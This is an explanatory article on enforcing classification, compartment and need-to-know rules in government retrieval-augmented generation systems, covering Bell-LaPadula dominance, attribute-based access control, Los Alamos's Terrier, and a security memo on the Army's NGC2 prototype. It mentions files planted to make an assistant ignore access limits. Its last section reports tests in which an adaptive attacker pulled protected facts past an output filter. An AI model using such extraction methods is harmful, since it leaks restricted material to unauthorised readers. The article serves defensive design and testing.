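# Enforcing need-to-know and compartment access in government retrieval-augmented generation

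## Need-to-know, compartments and how document retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Government agencies, like companies, want RAG because their staff have more documents than they have time to read. But two people in the same government office may have permission to read different documents, and an assistant that serves both must answer each person using only the documents that person may read. It must do this even if somebody has planted a file in the store containing instructions to ignore those limits.

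Most of the access rules predate language models and were written for human readers and custodians. Some of them translate into software almost word for word, but need-to-know does not.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

In the United States, classification rules come mainly from *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order is still in force. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, signed new appeal procedures under it. The announcement, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (ISOO, 2026), cites the order as the source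 of the classification rules and mentions no amendment. The most notable exception to the order is nuclear weapons information, which Congress governs through the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

Obama's executive order on classified information set three conditions for access. An agency head or a delegate must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that they need specific classified information to perform or assist with an authorised government task. Need-to-know therefore depends on the particular information and task as well as the person, whereas a clearance applies to the person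 alone. The order treats need-to-know as a separate requirement, which agencies may waive for historians and former presidents.

A compartment is a named subset of classified information that requires its own approval to read, whatever the reader's clearance level. Many people with Top Secret clearances will therefore never learn what most compartments contain. The order's term for this is "special access program". Unless the President authorises otherwise, only six officials (the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments) or their principal deputies may create one. Where no statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for its level would not protect it. They must also keep the number of readers "reasonably small".

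A computer needs two machine-readable records to apply these rules. The label records a document's level, compartments and handling limits, and the entitlement records what a user is approved to read. Labels start as markings on paper or in a file header. Under the order, the originating agency must show which portions of a document are classified and at what level. Anyone who later summarises or paraphrases the material must carry the markings forward.

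Nearly all markings arise in that second way. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. ISOO published no government-wide counts after that year because the agencies' data were so poor. Enforcing labels in software means assuming they are accurate, which is a fairly large assumption.

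### Dominance, and two analysts

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s, turned the paper rules into mathematics for computers that people with different clearances would share. The part that matters most here is dominance. User *u* may read document *d* only if

level(*u*) ≥ level(*d*) and compartments(*d*) ⊆ compartments(*u*)

The first half compares levels, with Top Secret above Secret and Secret above Confidential. The second half is a subset test, which requires every compartment on the document's label to appear in the user's entitlement. A user who holds only one of a document's two compartments can't access it.

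Bell and LaPadula paired this with a rule about writing, which stops a program that has read Top Secret material from copying it into a Secret file. Dorothy Denning generalised the scheme in 1976. In her lattice, any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both, made up of the higher level and all the compartments from either label. Sometimes neither label dominates the other, as with Secret BIRCH and Top Secret ALDER (invented compartment names). A text that draws on both needs the label Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH. Information-flow control, which tracks labels through a computation, is based on this way of combining labels.

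Suppose an agency stores 10,000 chunks, which are passages cut from documents and indexed separately. Of these, 6,000 are Secret with no compartment, 3,000 are Top Secret in compartment ALDER, and 1,000 are Top Secret in both ALDER and BIRCH. Analysts Kim and Ortiz both have Top Secret clearances and approval for ALDER, but only Ortiz has approval for BIRCH.

| Label on the chunk | Number of chunks | Kim (Top Secret, ALDER) | Ortiz (Top Secret, ALDER and BIRCH) |
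|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 6,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Top Secret ALDER | 3,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH | 1,000 | Fails: no BIRCH approval | Passes |

Kim passes the test for 9,000 chunks and Ortiz for all 10,000. They have the same clearance level, so a system that checked only levels would show Kim 1,000 chunks that Kim isn't permitted to see.

### Why need-to-know is more than dominance

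The formula gives one necessary condition for access, and need-to-know is another. Suppose Kim's job this month is to track arms shipments through a particular port. The 6,000 Secret chunks include passages from an inspection of an air base on another continent. Kim's entitlement dominates their labels, but none of Kim's tasks requires them, so under the order Kim should not have them.

Then Kim moves to another team. Kim's clearance stays the same, and so does the ALDER approval until somebody reviews it. Both sides of the formula are unchanged, but Kim no longer needs to know about the port. Obama required agencies to update their recurring distribution of classified information at least once a year, and recipients to report relevant changes in their status. That suits distribution lists, but a year is a long time for a search system that answers hundreds of questions a day.

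Labels also change with time. Each original classification decision must set a date or event for declassification, after which the information is, with limited exceptions, no longer classified. An index that still uses the label copied at ingestion will then err harmlessly, by refusing people who could read the text. The formula also omits some handling rules. An agency can mark a document so that other agencies must ask permission before passing it on, and in an emergency an agency head may disclose information to people who are not normally eligible for it. A fuller rule would be roughly that *u* may read *d* for task *t* only if *u* dominates *d*, the handling limits on *d* allow it, and *u* currently needs *d* for *t*. Software can compute the first condition and most of the second, but a person has to decide the third, or at least what counts as evidence for it.

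### Discovering a document and reading it

The intelligence agencies' procedure for that decision is Intelligence Community Directive 501, a January 2009 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The directive separates discovery, which is learning that information exists, from retrieval of its content. Intelligence staff are responsible for discovering information that could help their assigned mission and requesting what they find. The agencies that hold the information are stewards with a "responsibility to provide" it, in the wording of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Information Sharing and Audit Data*. New computer systems must support automated discovery and retrieval, according to Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009), and this would seem to include RAG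 assistants.

ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), the guidance that accompanies the directive, explains most clearly how a request for content works. Discovering content does not count as requesting it, so if the steward has not already made it available, the analyst writes to the steward, giving a role and an assigned mission need. The steward must accept this as satisfying need-to-know unless specific information indicates otherwise. To refuse, the steward must set out specific facts showing that the risk significantly outweighs the analyst's need, or that a legal restriction forbids disclosure. Review boards from the two agencies then try to settle any dispute, perhaps with a partial or sanitised version, and the Director of National Intelligence decides any dispute they cannot settle. The time limits add up to 40 business days before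 an ordinary dispute reaches the Director.

The presumption in the analyst's favour is easy to automate, since a system can store role and mission need as data and treat a match as sufficient in the ordinary case. Refusal is much harder to automate, because weighing the risk of one disclosure against one analyst's need takes a person who knows the material, and an assistant has to decide for dozens of chunks in about a second.

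RAG also tends to blur the distinction between discovery and retrieval. Kim can use a library catalogue to find out that a report exists and which office to write to, whereas a RAG assistant gives Kim the report's contents. If the steward of the ALDER-BIRCH material has made it discoverable, the right response to Kim's question might be only a title and a contact. The Director of National Intelligence can also exempt information from discovery on an agency head's recommendation, in which case the assistant should not reveal even the title.

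### Deciding by attributes

Rules with this many conditions are usually enforced with attribute-based access control (ABAC). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as deciding whether to allow an operation by checking attributes against a policy. The attributes describe the user, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the circumstances, such as the time or the network. A policy might let Kim read a chunk when Kim's entitlement dominates the chunk's label, Kim's current assignment matches the project recorded on the chunk, and the session is running on a Top Secret network. The second condition is meant to capture need-to-know, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the assignment records.

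Engineers normally split access control between two components. A policy decision point receives the attributes, evaluates the policy and returns "permit" or "deny". A policy enforcement point sits on the path to the data and carries out the decision. In a RAG system, the enforcement point is typically the search service or a software layer around it. The policy can't protect text that users can reach by bypassing the enforcement point, such as through a cache of earlier answers shared by all users.

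The older alternative is role-based access control. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, say "ALDER analyst", and assigns the role to people. This is simple to run and easy to audit, and it may be enough for an office with a dozen stable jobs. It fits compartments badly, though, because permissions from several roles normally add up. Any one role is then enough to open a document, whereas dominance requires every compartment at once. Separate ALDER and BIRCH roles can't express a requirement for both, so the administrator needs another role for the combination. With *n* compartments there are 2ⁿ possible combinations at each level, so ten compartments and three levels give 3,072. A real system would need far fewer roles, since most combinations will never have a member, but each new compartment or project adds more. An ABAC policy handles all the combinations with a single subset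 test.

ABAC needs good data about people, however. ODNI's *ICPG 500.2*, the intelligence agencies' guidance on attribute-based authorisation, requires attributes to come from authoritative sources and stay accurate and current. If the personnel system takes three weeks to register Kim's move, the policy will keep producing wrong results until then. When ICD 501 came out, the intelligence agencies did not yet have this capability, and Nextgov reported that until they did, agency leaders would decide which employees could take part in the exchange.

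The same guidance requires that attributes be attributable to "a person or process". This distinction matters for an assistant, which is a process with its own account. That account can often read the whole store because it has to index everything. When Kim asks a question, the system must check Kim's entitlement, because a check against the assistant's would pass every request.

### From file to answer

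A RAG system does most of its processing before anyone asks a question. In the first step, ingestion, software collects files and extracts their text. It should also read each file's security label at this stage. The label is easy to lose because it may be in a page header or in file properties that text extraction discards. A cautious system does not index a file whose label it cannot read.

Next the software cuts the text into chunks, often a few hundred words each. These chunks seldom line up with the portions that the author marked. If a chunk contains the end of a Secret paragraph and the start of a Top Secret ALDER one, it needs the label that dominates both, Top Secret ALDER. Giving every chunk the label of the whole document is safer but cruder, because one ALDER paragraph in a forty-page Secret report would then close all forty pages to people without ALDER access, including those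 entitled to read the rest.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, commonly several hundred numbers long. Texts about similar things get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *q* and *c*:

similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|)

If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 to a chunk at (1, 0), so the search would rank the first chunk higher. This calculation compares subject matter and doesn't use the chunks' labels, so the passage that best answers Kim's question may well be one Kim isn't allowed to read. The index therefore has to store each chunk's label next to its embedding.

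When a question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and runs a nearest-neighbour search for the *k* closest chunks, where *k* is often around ten. A computer can compare the question with every chunk in a store of 10,000. Stores with many millions of chunks generally use approximate indexes, which skip most of the comparisons and sometimes miss a close match. The system then pastes the text of the chosen chunks into the model's context (the text the model can read as it writes), along with the question and some instructions. The model writes an answer, ideally citing the chunks it used.

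Suppose Kim and Ortiz both ask which ports a certain convoy used in March, and the ten nearest chunks are two Secret, four Top Secret ALDER and four Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH. Ortiz may receive an answer drawn from all ten if the convoy is part of Ortiz's work. Kim may receive one drawn from six at most. If the four ALDER-BIRCH chunks enter the context for Kim's question anyway, the only remaining protection is an instruction to the model not to reveal them, which is a weak control for Top Secret material. The system therefore has to check access before it assembles the context. It can do this before the search ranks the chunks (pre-filtering) or after (post-filtering), and the choice affects both security and answer quality.

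The answer is also a new document. Obama defined derivative classification to include paraphrasing, restating and generating classified information in a new form. If Ortiz's answer draws on all ten chunks, it should therefore be labeled Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH, and Ortiz is not allowed to forward it to Kim. Officials can also classify a combination of items higher than any single item in it, a rule called compilation, which may raise the label further.

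All of this depends on the documents staying in the store, where each chunk has its own label and software can withhold it from one user while giving it to another. Training a model on a document spreads its content across billions of shared weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, and no one can pick out the weights that hold a given fact and switch them off for Kim alone. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), a proposed text that covers information on US persons rather than compartments, also distinguishes "modification", which changes a model's weights, from "augmentation", which connects the model to additional data without changing its weights. Under that guidance, if an agency fine-tunes a model on intelligence collected under particular query rules, those rules apply to prompts to the model. If compartments were treated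 the same way, a model fine-tuned on all 10,000 chunks would need the label Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH, and Kim could not use it even to ask about the 9,000 chunks that Kim's entitlement covers.

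## Two government platforms: Los Alamos's Terrier and the Army's command-and-control prototype

Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the two US laboratories that design nuclear explosives, runs a RAG assistant called Terrier on its classified network. Weapons researchers ask questions in a chat window, and Terrier searches more than two million documents for answers. A clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to read those documents. In slides for a 3 March talk, *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI*, Ham (2026) described "Security and Enforcing Need to Know" as Terrier's "Number One Mission".

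### What Terrier searches

The laboratory's archive holds tens of millions of documents from eight decades of weapons work, including records from the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, which made most of the plutonium cores for US weapons before it closed. In *Titan on the Red*, Ali (2021), the archive's director, reports that by 2021 staff had digitised less than 10% of the holdings and catalogued less than 10% of what they had digitised. About 2.4 million digitised documents were not yet searchable, and cataloguing them at the existing pace would have taken more than 400 years. Ali described plans for a single search tool that would extract metadata from several repositories, much as Terrier does.

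Bartman (2026) reports in *Fetching for knowledge* that Terrier now covers a repository called the Online Vault and shared drives with historic documents from Los Alamos and Rocky Flats. The laboratory plans to add more repositories. Terrier can't search unscanned paper, so a researcher who finds nothing may have asked about a document that isn't in the system yet.

### How a document gets in

Ingestion starts with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of typed or handwritten pages into text. Older OCR tools often misread pages, and the errors carried over into the index. The Terrier team has since rescanned documents with better tools. Language models then summarise the documents, pick out keywords and extract metadata, which weapons experts can review.

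The metadata can feed into a knowledge graph, a map of weapons concepts and the relationships between them. Los Alamos engineers began building the graph by interviewing weapons experts. *Mapping knowledge for machines* (Bartman, 2025) describes this process in more detail. Physicists, engineers and manufacturers may use different words for the same thing, and the graph lets a search in one profession's vocabulary find documents written in another's.

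During ingestion, Terrier also links documents to need-to-know access groups. The laboratory's public accounts don't specify the method, and Ham writes only that it does this "dynamically". Tiffany Clendenin, who manages Terrier, told Bartman that cataloguing and indexing the eight decades of documents would take a human about 2,000 years, so staff are presumably not choosing groups for each document by hand. The software might copy permissions from the repository where it found a file, read the markings on the page, or use a model to infer the group from the text. Copied permissions would carry over any errors in the originals. A model might correct some of those errors, but it would also make new ones.

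They also leave open whether the index stores a group's name or a list of its members. If it stores the name and the search service looks up the membership for each question, removing Kim from a group takes effect at Kim's next question. If ingestion copies the members into the index, Kim keeps access until the next index update.

Terrier answers questions with material from the documents and links to them. It also suggests topics and questions based on the user's searches and selected documents. Bartman contrasts Terrier's answers with the generalised text of an ordinary chatbot. But Ham lists preventing hallucinations (made-up statements) among the project's challenges, so a model apparently writes at least part of what users read. Ham also describes the model as easy to swap. If other software checks permissions before any text reaches the model, this would suit access control well, because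 changing the model couldn't change who may read what.

### Who defines the access groups

The Department of Energy (DOE) has its own access rules for nuclear weapons information, currently set out in *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), an order it approved on 5 August 2026. Weapon data may exist only on networks whose controls limit it to people with the right clearance, any special authorisation that applies, and a valid need to know for "the specific information being accessed", rather than for weapon data in general.

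Even the clearance test involves more than comparing levels. DOE distinguishes Restricted Data, which includes weapon design and manufacture, from Formerly Restricted Data, which mainly concerns the military use of weapons. A person with an L clearance, the lower of DOE's two, may have access to Secret Formerly Restricted Data but not to Secret Restricted Data. DOE also has three active need-to-know categories, Sigma 14, 15 and 20, which have their own access rules and work much like compartments.

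A rule that met these requirements might let user *u* read document *d* only if all three of these conditions hold:

- clearance(*u*) covers the level and category of *d*
- Sigma(*d*) ⊆ Sigma(*u*)
- groups(*d*) ∩ groups(*u*) ≠ ∅

The Sigma test is the same subset test used for compartments. The group test requires only one group in common, because people can need the same document for unrelated reasons. A report on plutonium casting might be useful to both a production engineer and a safety analyst, and neither has to belong to the other's group. Ham doesn't give Terrier's actual rule.

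The order also requires someone to review all newly created weapon data for Sigma content and mark it appropriately. Terrier's models write summaries automatically, and a summary that repeats weapon data from a report would seem to count as new weapon data. Staff may open an old, unmodified document with obsolete Sigma markings without reviewing it, but they must review it before distributing it within the nuclear weapons complex. It isn't obvious whether showing a passage to a user in a chat window counts as access or distribution.

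Ham writes that Terrier depends on several governance bodies to define its access groups. One is the Weapons Programs Data Governance Council, which Los Alamos's Weapons Research Services division facilitates, according to the *WRS Capabilities Booklet* (Schaeffer, 2025). Others work across the whole weapons complex, including a senior steering group for digital transformation and the data governance team of PRIDE. PRIDE supplies engineering software to about 20,000 users. Ham wants the access groups to be "FAIRified", meaning findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, so that different systems can use the same ones.

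Somebody still has to decide who belongs in each group. *Need-to-Know (NTK) Considerations for High Volume Data Access* (Byrnes, 2022) described how this worked at Sandia National Laboratories, also part of the weapons complex. Sandia puts documents into "information collections", virtual containers whose contents share one need-to-know rule. An employee called an information holder decides who gets access to each collection. Byrnes found that these decisions were often subjective and that rules conflicted between repositories and sites. In most cases, nobody required or validated a document's security metadata. After release, data was often inaccessible, sometimes even to its author.

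Byrnes called for a cross-site team to govern access. Four years later, *Mission Domain Working Groups* (Cade, Byrnes and colleagues, 2026) listed a shared need-to-know approach among the main things PRIDE's governance team provides, but described a working group on need-to-know as only a "potential future" one. The day after Ham's talk, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for the weapons complex, said it hoped to hold the first meeting of its data governance board by the end of that month (NNSA, 2026). Its policy on data access was still a draft, and it described its data infrastructure as "currently inadequate".

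Los Alamos therefore launched Terrier before the wider complex had settled its access rules. Terrier may well have good groups for its own two million documents, since the laboratory already controls access to them. Access control will get harder if Terrier connects to other sites, where the same group name could mean something else. Bordoloi (2026) reported in *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Environment for Secret Nuclear Data* that in July 2026 the administration launched a cloud for Secret Restricted Data that will link its laboratories, plants and sites. Ham gave no date for connecting Terrier to the complex's shared classified network.

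### What a user without access sees

Los Alamos has published very little about what happens when the best answer is in a document that the user isn't allowed to read. Bartman reports that the team overcame the obstacle of clearance and need-to-know within the past year, but doesn't explain how. Ham's title calls Terrier "Permission-Aware", but none of the slides describes a refusal.

Terrier could silently omit the document. This hides the document's existence, but the researcher then can't tell whether it is restricted, undigitised or nonexistent. Terrier could instead show a title and the name of an information holder to ask, much as the intelligence agencies separate discovering a document from retrieving it.

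The restriction also has to cover more than the document's text. Terrier offers previews, metadata, summaries and filters alongside its search results, some of them AI-generated, and each can reveal information from the document. Byrnes warned that relationships between pieces of data may need their own classification and need-to-know metadata, and a knowledge graph consists largely of relationships. If the graph links a material in one Secret report to a component in another group's Secret report, a user who may read only one of them could learn something about the other from the link. Neither Ham nor Bartman explains whether Terrier hides such links, whether it checks access before or after ranking the results, or whether anybody has tested it with users who should be denied access.

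### Livermore's separate collections

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other design laboratory, lets individual projects upload document collections for their own users. Westlund's *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (April 2026) describes the service as having "limited availability for per project implementations". Software extracts the text and stores the embeddings in the ChromaDB database, and the computing centre's login service verifies each user's identity. Users work in Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface with a built-in retrieval engine (LLNL, 2025). Livermore also hosts language models on its classified network, but Westlund doesn't specify whether the retrieval service runs there.

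With separate stores, a bug in the search software or a user who finds a way to probe the index puts only one project's documents at risk. Access decisions are also easier to understand. A project leader can usually judge whether a colleague belongs on the project, but few people could explain all the groups that determine which of two million documents one researcher can see.

But separation replaces the access check only when every member of a project may read everything in its store. Suppose Kim's port project has 500 chunks, including 50 marked Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH that Kim may not read. The project can remove the 50 chunks, exclude Kim, or filter results inside the store. Filtering requires most of the machinery the separate store was supposed to avoid. Verifying Kim's identity doesn't help with this choice, because the system also needs Kim's access permissions.

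Copies are another problem. If five projects need the same report, they may end up with five copies and five indexes, which use extra computing resources. When the report's label changes, somebody has to update all five. Under DOE's order, staff are to keep copies of weapon data to a minimum. Byrnes had already found that the same data was accessible to different people in different repositories, and a separate AI index for each project could easily make this worse.

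The biggest drawback of separate stores is that they make documents harder to find. Jennifer Roos, Terrier's technical lead, told Bartman that most of the people who created Los Alamos's documents have left. A researcher may not know that somebody at Rocky Flats solved the same problem in the 1960s, and so wouldn't know which project's store to ask for. A search of a shared store can find that report. Livermore's arrangement seems safer for a small project with a stable team and a known set of documents. Separate stores would defeat much of the purpose of an archive, so an archive has to rely almost entirely on access groups to keep documents from the wrong readers.

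One compromise is to share a catalogue but keep the contents separate. Livermore does part of this with its Unified Storage Namespace, a searchable index of file names, attributes and tags from several storage systems, which Westlund describes as "Metadata Only!" Users could find a file there and then ask its owner for access. However, Westlund presents the index as a separate service from the project collections, and names and tags can need protection too.

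### The Army's prototype

The US Army had trouble with a shared data store in 2025, while building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Army had awarded a $100 million prototype contract to Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, whose partners included Microsoft and the data analytics company Palantir. NGC2 has four layers: applications, data, computing infrastructure, and the radios and satellite links that carry messages. The applications all draw on the same data layer.

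On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo about the prototype's security. Breaking Defense obtained the memo and was the first to report on it. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli as finding "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". He also warned of insider threats, outside attacks and data spillage, and criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

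Reuters also saw the memo, in which Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what" (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or operational need. The prototype therefore enforced neither dominance nor need-to-know. It also kept no log of what users did, so the Army could not have found out who had read a particular file. Outside companies had supplied applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to assess. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

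This failure was in the data platform rather than a language model. Chiulli complained that the platform gave every user access to everything, which would have been just as much a problem in a prototype with no AI.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said in a statement that the Army had helped the vendor triage the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place", according to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025). Garciga told Reuters on 3 October that many fixes had taken days or weeks and that probably only one application still had vulnerabilities.

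These replies don't contradict the memo. Chiulli was describing a prototype at one moment, and engineers can patch a flaw in an application within days. Palantir's answer concerns flaws in its own product, which could be sound even if the system around it gave every user full access. None of the replies explains how the Army fixed the access problem. The Army could have quickly limited each application to certain roles, but controlling access to individual pieces of data requires labels on the data and reliable records about the users.

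The Army was still working on both later that month. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for networks, told reporters at a conference that the Army was implementing attribute-based access control, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He described this as a goal and asked how to "tag, and label that data" to protect it as it moves. His remarks suggest that the Army lacked the means for a thorough fix, but they don't prove that the prototype remained open, because he was talking about the Army's data in general.

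In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide NGC2's common data layer as the work moved beyond prototypes (Breaking Defense, *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, 2026). In July, about 10,000 soldiers took part in a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert, where some equipment overheated and connections dropped fairly often. The division's commander called the system "ready, but not done" (DefenseScoop, *‘Ready, but not done’*, 2026). The Army plans to deliver core parts to its Pacific-focused I Corps next.

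The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule for this nor an estimate of the full cost. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $140 million (4%) for the data layer.

Every application now also goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. During one recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in an application and quarantined it automatically. These measures address Chiulli's complaints about unassessed software. Axios reports nothing about which soldiers can read which data, and GAO concentrated on user needs, schedule and cost, so it is hard to tell from public accounts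 how far the Army has solved the problem Chiulli put first.

### Dependence on entitlement data

GAO reports that the Army expects AI services to help share information from the data layer. If the Army had connected a RAG assistant to the prototype as Chiulli found it, the assistant would have checked Kim's access to each chunk with the platform, and the platform would have approved every one. The check would have worked correctly but removed nothing. Kim would also not have had to know which application held a file, because the assistant would have found the relevant passage in any of them. A retrieval assistant can enforce only the entitlements that the document store and the identity system supply, and it makes any excess access much easier to use.

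A more cautious assistant would withhold any chunk for which it lacked a valid label and entitlement, which on that prototype might have meant withholding everything. Sandia's authors who couldn't open their own documents had roughly this problem. Refusing by default is usually right for classified material, because a wrong disclosure may be permanent, which is worse than the delay from a wrong refusal. But if refusals are frequent enough, staff will press for broader access groups, which would again give some people more access than they need.

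Delays in updating entitlement records can affect many people at once. Information managers at LLNL (2024) asked how often new employees wait weeks or months to join the access groups they need. The number of people with outdated records is roughly the number of changes per year multiplied by the average delay in years. For illustration, take PRIDE's 20,000 users and assume that each changes assignment every two years and that the records take three weeks to catch up:

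10,000 changes per year × 3/52 years ≈ 577 people

On an average day, an assistant would then apply outdated permissions to almost 600 people, even if its software worked correctly. Some would lack documents they need, while others would still have access to documents from their last job and would have less reason to report the error.

Long-lived documents add to the problem. Byrnes estimated that people usually spend one to three months creating or editing a piece of design data, while others may need to read it for 75 years. A group made up of the original authors soon stops matching the people who need the document. Information holders are supposed to review access periodically, but Byrnes found that they could see little of what each person had read.

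An assistant could help with that by logging every chunk it retrieves and the person it retrieved it for. If Kim has opened nothing from a collection in a year, the information holder has a reason to ask whether Kim still needs access to it. But the log has to identify Kim. If the assistant queries the store through its own account and the store records only that account, the information holder will see everyone's activity under one account with access to everything and won't be able to tell what Kim opened.

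## Experiments on where the access check is made

Even with accurate labels and entitlements, a RAG system can compare them too late. The system answers Kim's question in several stages, and engineers can put the access check at almost any of them. Researchers have measured how much the placement matters, mostly in commercial systems shared by several customers, or "tenants". Tenants are simpler than compartments because a document usually belongs to one tenant and needs only one permission, but text can reach an unauthorized reader by the same routes in both.

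### Five places for the check

With separate indexes, an agency gives each group of readers or each label its own index, and the search service opens only those Kim may use. With pre-filtering, all the chunks share one index, and the service ranks only those Kim may read. With a check during the search, the service tests chunks as it moves through an approximate index and keeps only the permitted ones as results. With post-filtering, the service ranks all the chunks, then discards forbidden ones from the top results. An output filter acts on the finished answer, after the model has read whatever the search returned.

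| Placement | What reaches the model | How a fault exposes data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | The closest chunks from the indexes Kim may use | The service opens the wrong index, or somebody files a chunk in the wrong one |
| Pre-filtering | The closest permitted chunks | A query omits the access condition, or a chunk has the wrong label |
| During the search | Permitted chunks, though the search may miss some close ones | A bug returns a chunk that the search should only have passed through |
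| Post-filtering | Any permitted chunks among the top results | Some path through the software skips the filter when the forbidden text is already in memory |
| Output filter | Permitted and forbidden chunks alike | The filter doesn't recognise a forbidden fact in the answer |

All of these methods except the output filter keep forbidden text from the model when they work. They differ mainly in how they fail and how many useful chunks they retrieve. In the convoy example, four of the ten nearest chunks were Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH, which Kim may not read. Pre-filtering would supply the six permitted chunks and the next four permitted ones. Post-filtering would supply only the six, and Kim might infer something about the forbidden documents from the missing results. With an output filter, all ten would enter the model's context.

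### Filtering the finished answer

In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and also tested an output filter. The test used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. For each document, people wrote questions about three facts, which the attacker never saw. The attacker was a program that could make three queries, and it chose each one after reading the previous reply. The filter deleted any run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that matched a protected document.

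With the filter on, no answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, contained 20 consecutive tokens of protected text. But the attacker still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts (58 of 120, from the 40 documents in this part of the test), compared with 60.0% without the filter. A filter that compares wording can't recognise a fact, such as a convoy's use of a certain port in March, when it is stated in different words.

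The result depended heavily on the number of queries. The attacker had recovered only 3.3% of the facts after one query and 5.0% after two, so the filter would have seemed to work in a test with one question per document. In 51 of the 118 papers, the attacker was allowed only one query, and in just 11 could the attacker make several queries and adapt them to the replies.

The sample was only forty documents, and the confidence intervals with and without the filter overlap, so the filter may have made hardly any difference to the recovery of facts. The attacker did much better on Wikipedia documents (62.7%) than on scientific papers (24.4%). The model may have known some of the Wikipedia facts from its training, in which case 48.3% is an overestimate of how much leaked from the documents. Models should mostly not know the contents of an agency's classified reports from training.

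Liu and colleagues also combined the filter with an access check before the model, and recovery fell to 22.5%. The model was allowed to use some of the test documents for answers but not to quote them, and the access check correctly let these through, so the remaining recoveries don't mean that it failed. When all the labels were correct, it blocked every document that the user lacked access to.

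*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Sibo Liu, 2026) gives a more basic reason not to rely on an output filter. Once forbidden text is in the context, the model has already read it, and deleting words from the response can't undo that. Checking the answer may not reveal the problem, since a model can write an acceptable answer from a context that contains a forbidden fact. In a classified system, the context may also go into logs and the saved conversation. If Kim's context contained ALDER-BIRCH text, those records would need the ALDER-BIRCH label even if Kim saw none of that text.

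### Checking before or after ranking

Practitioners disagree about whether to check access before or after the search ranks the chunks. The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source permissions system, recommends checking after retrieval and before the documents reach the model "in all cases". Namboothiri argues for the opposite order, called Authorization-First Retrieval, in which access rules determine which chunks are candidates before the software compares their meaning with the question.

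Liu and colleagues report Namboothiri's best-known result, that retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. They don't describe the documents or permissions behind it, or explain which part of the system counted as exposed. A working post-filter would remove forbidden passages before they reached the model, so the figure is presumably the share of base queries for which the search brought forbidden text as far as the application.

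A figure that high doesn't require unusual permissions. Kim passes the dominance test for 90% of the example store. If forbidden chunks are evenly spread, at least one would appear in Kim's top ten about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For a user who could read 82% of the store, it would be 86%. The percentage depends heavily on who is asking and how many results the system fetches. Still, the figure shows that the post-filter would have to remove chunks on most questions, so a bug in it would have many chances to let one through.

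The best argument for checking afterwards is that the service can consult current permission records, whereas pre-filtering often relies on copies in the index. A system can also do both. Sibo Liu's design narrows the candidates before ranking and checks again before each call to the model.

Liu tested this on the memory of a personal assistant that takes part in conversations with different people. Each item carries a list of the people present when the assistant recorded it, and may enter a context only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. An item derived from several others lists only the people who are on all of their lists. Likewise, a combined text gets the label that dominates all of its sources' labels.

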